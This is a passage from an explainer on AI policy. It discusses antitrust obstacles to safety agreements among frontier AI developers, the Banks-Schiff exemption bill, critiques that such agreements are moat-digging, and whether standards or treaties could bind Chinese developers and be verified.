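Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for the bill. Company lawyers often can't approve contact between researchers at competing firms quickly enough, and the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Several American companies may have similar models, and a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them, so restricting access achieves little unless the companies act together. But antitrust concerns have kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article's writers helped develop the proposal, so they aren't neutral.

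The exemption is narrow. Companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no substantial part of the action serving other ends. That could be hard to prove, because almost any joint delay also spares the participants some of the cost of racing. A cautious lawyer might still advise against a delay, since the company would learn whether the exemption covered it only after someone sued. The government could also stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

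The bill would permit agreements but do nothing to enforce them. It doesn't appoint anyone to check whether the participants keep their word, and it has no penalty for a company that promises to wait and then releases its model. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so outsiders might not know that an agreement existed.

| Proposal | Who verifies | What a defector loses | Developers that don't take part |
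|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's own testers | At first, only reputation | They may release without review unless a law requires it |
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators | Reputation, or legal penalties if Congress acts | A law could bind American ones, and a treaty Chinese ones |
| International standards | Whoever governments appoint | Access to markets, if governments enforce the standards | Bound only where governments adopt the standards |
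| Banks-Schiff bill | No one | Nothing under the bill | Free to continue |

Others doubt that companies need a new exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both sides may be right about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a test for dangerous biology questions is easy to defend under existing law, but an agreement to postpone a profitable product isn't.

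Congress had not created an antitrust exemption by early December. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but that bill had not become law (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for broader protection that would let them slow down together. The administration was hostile to this request.

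### Who would write the standard

Critics who accuse leading companies of moat-digging mean that these companies want rules that keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Holding every company to the same pace would help keep the leader ahead.

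The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. Suppose a standards body required an audit that cost $20 million. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, but 40 percent for a startup with $50 million. California avoids most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, but that also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. It would be better for the cost of testing to depend on how dangerous a model is. Someone would still have to judge the danger, and it shouldn't be a committee of the company's largest competitors.

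A joint standard may also be too weak, because companies find it easiest to agree on what they already do. In the earlier example, five developers' filters block 95, 90, 90, 85 and 40 percent of dangerous biology questions. If all five must consent, the last one can veto any minimum above 40 percent. If a majority can decide, the first three can set the minimum at 90 percent without changing anything, and the other two have to improve. The voting rule can therefore matter more than the companies' good intentions, provided that the outvoted companies can't leave the agreement.

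Even a minimum that everyone already meets has some value. In the earlier example of five developers with safety scores, the industry lost 120 points because the weakest developer cut its score from 40 to 10 and three others followed. An enforceable minimum of 40 would have prevented that first cut and the three that followed. It would not have made anyone safer, and if nobody had updated it as models became more capable, it would have protected people less each year.

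### Chinese developers

A minimum that binds only American companies would leave out some of their closest competitors. Just Security cites testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. A joint 90-day delay would use up at least half of that lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depended on distilling American models, because a later release would delay them too.

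ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis sees the body as a starting point for shared international standards, but Chinese companies would have little reason to accept rules they hadn't helped to write. The European Union has more direct power over them, because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. The EU could fine a Chinese developer or keep its model out of European products, though it couldn't recall weights people had already downloaded.

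Agreements between governments could go further. As ABC News reports, Amodei thinks the most feasible one would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI may improve itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Each side would keep its deterrent and would lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

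The comparison is weakest on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but research inside a data center looks much the same from outside whether or not it obeys a speed limit. A government would need inspectors in the other country's companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to admit them soon. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates, so it doesn't have to rely on China's word. In November, he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
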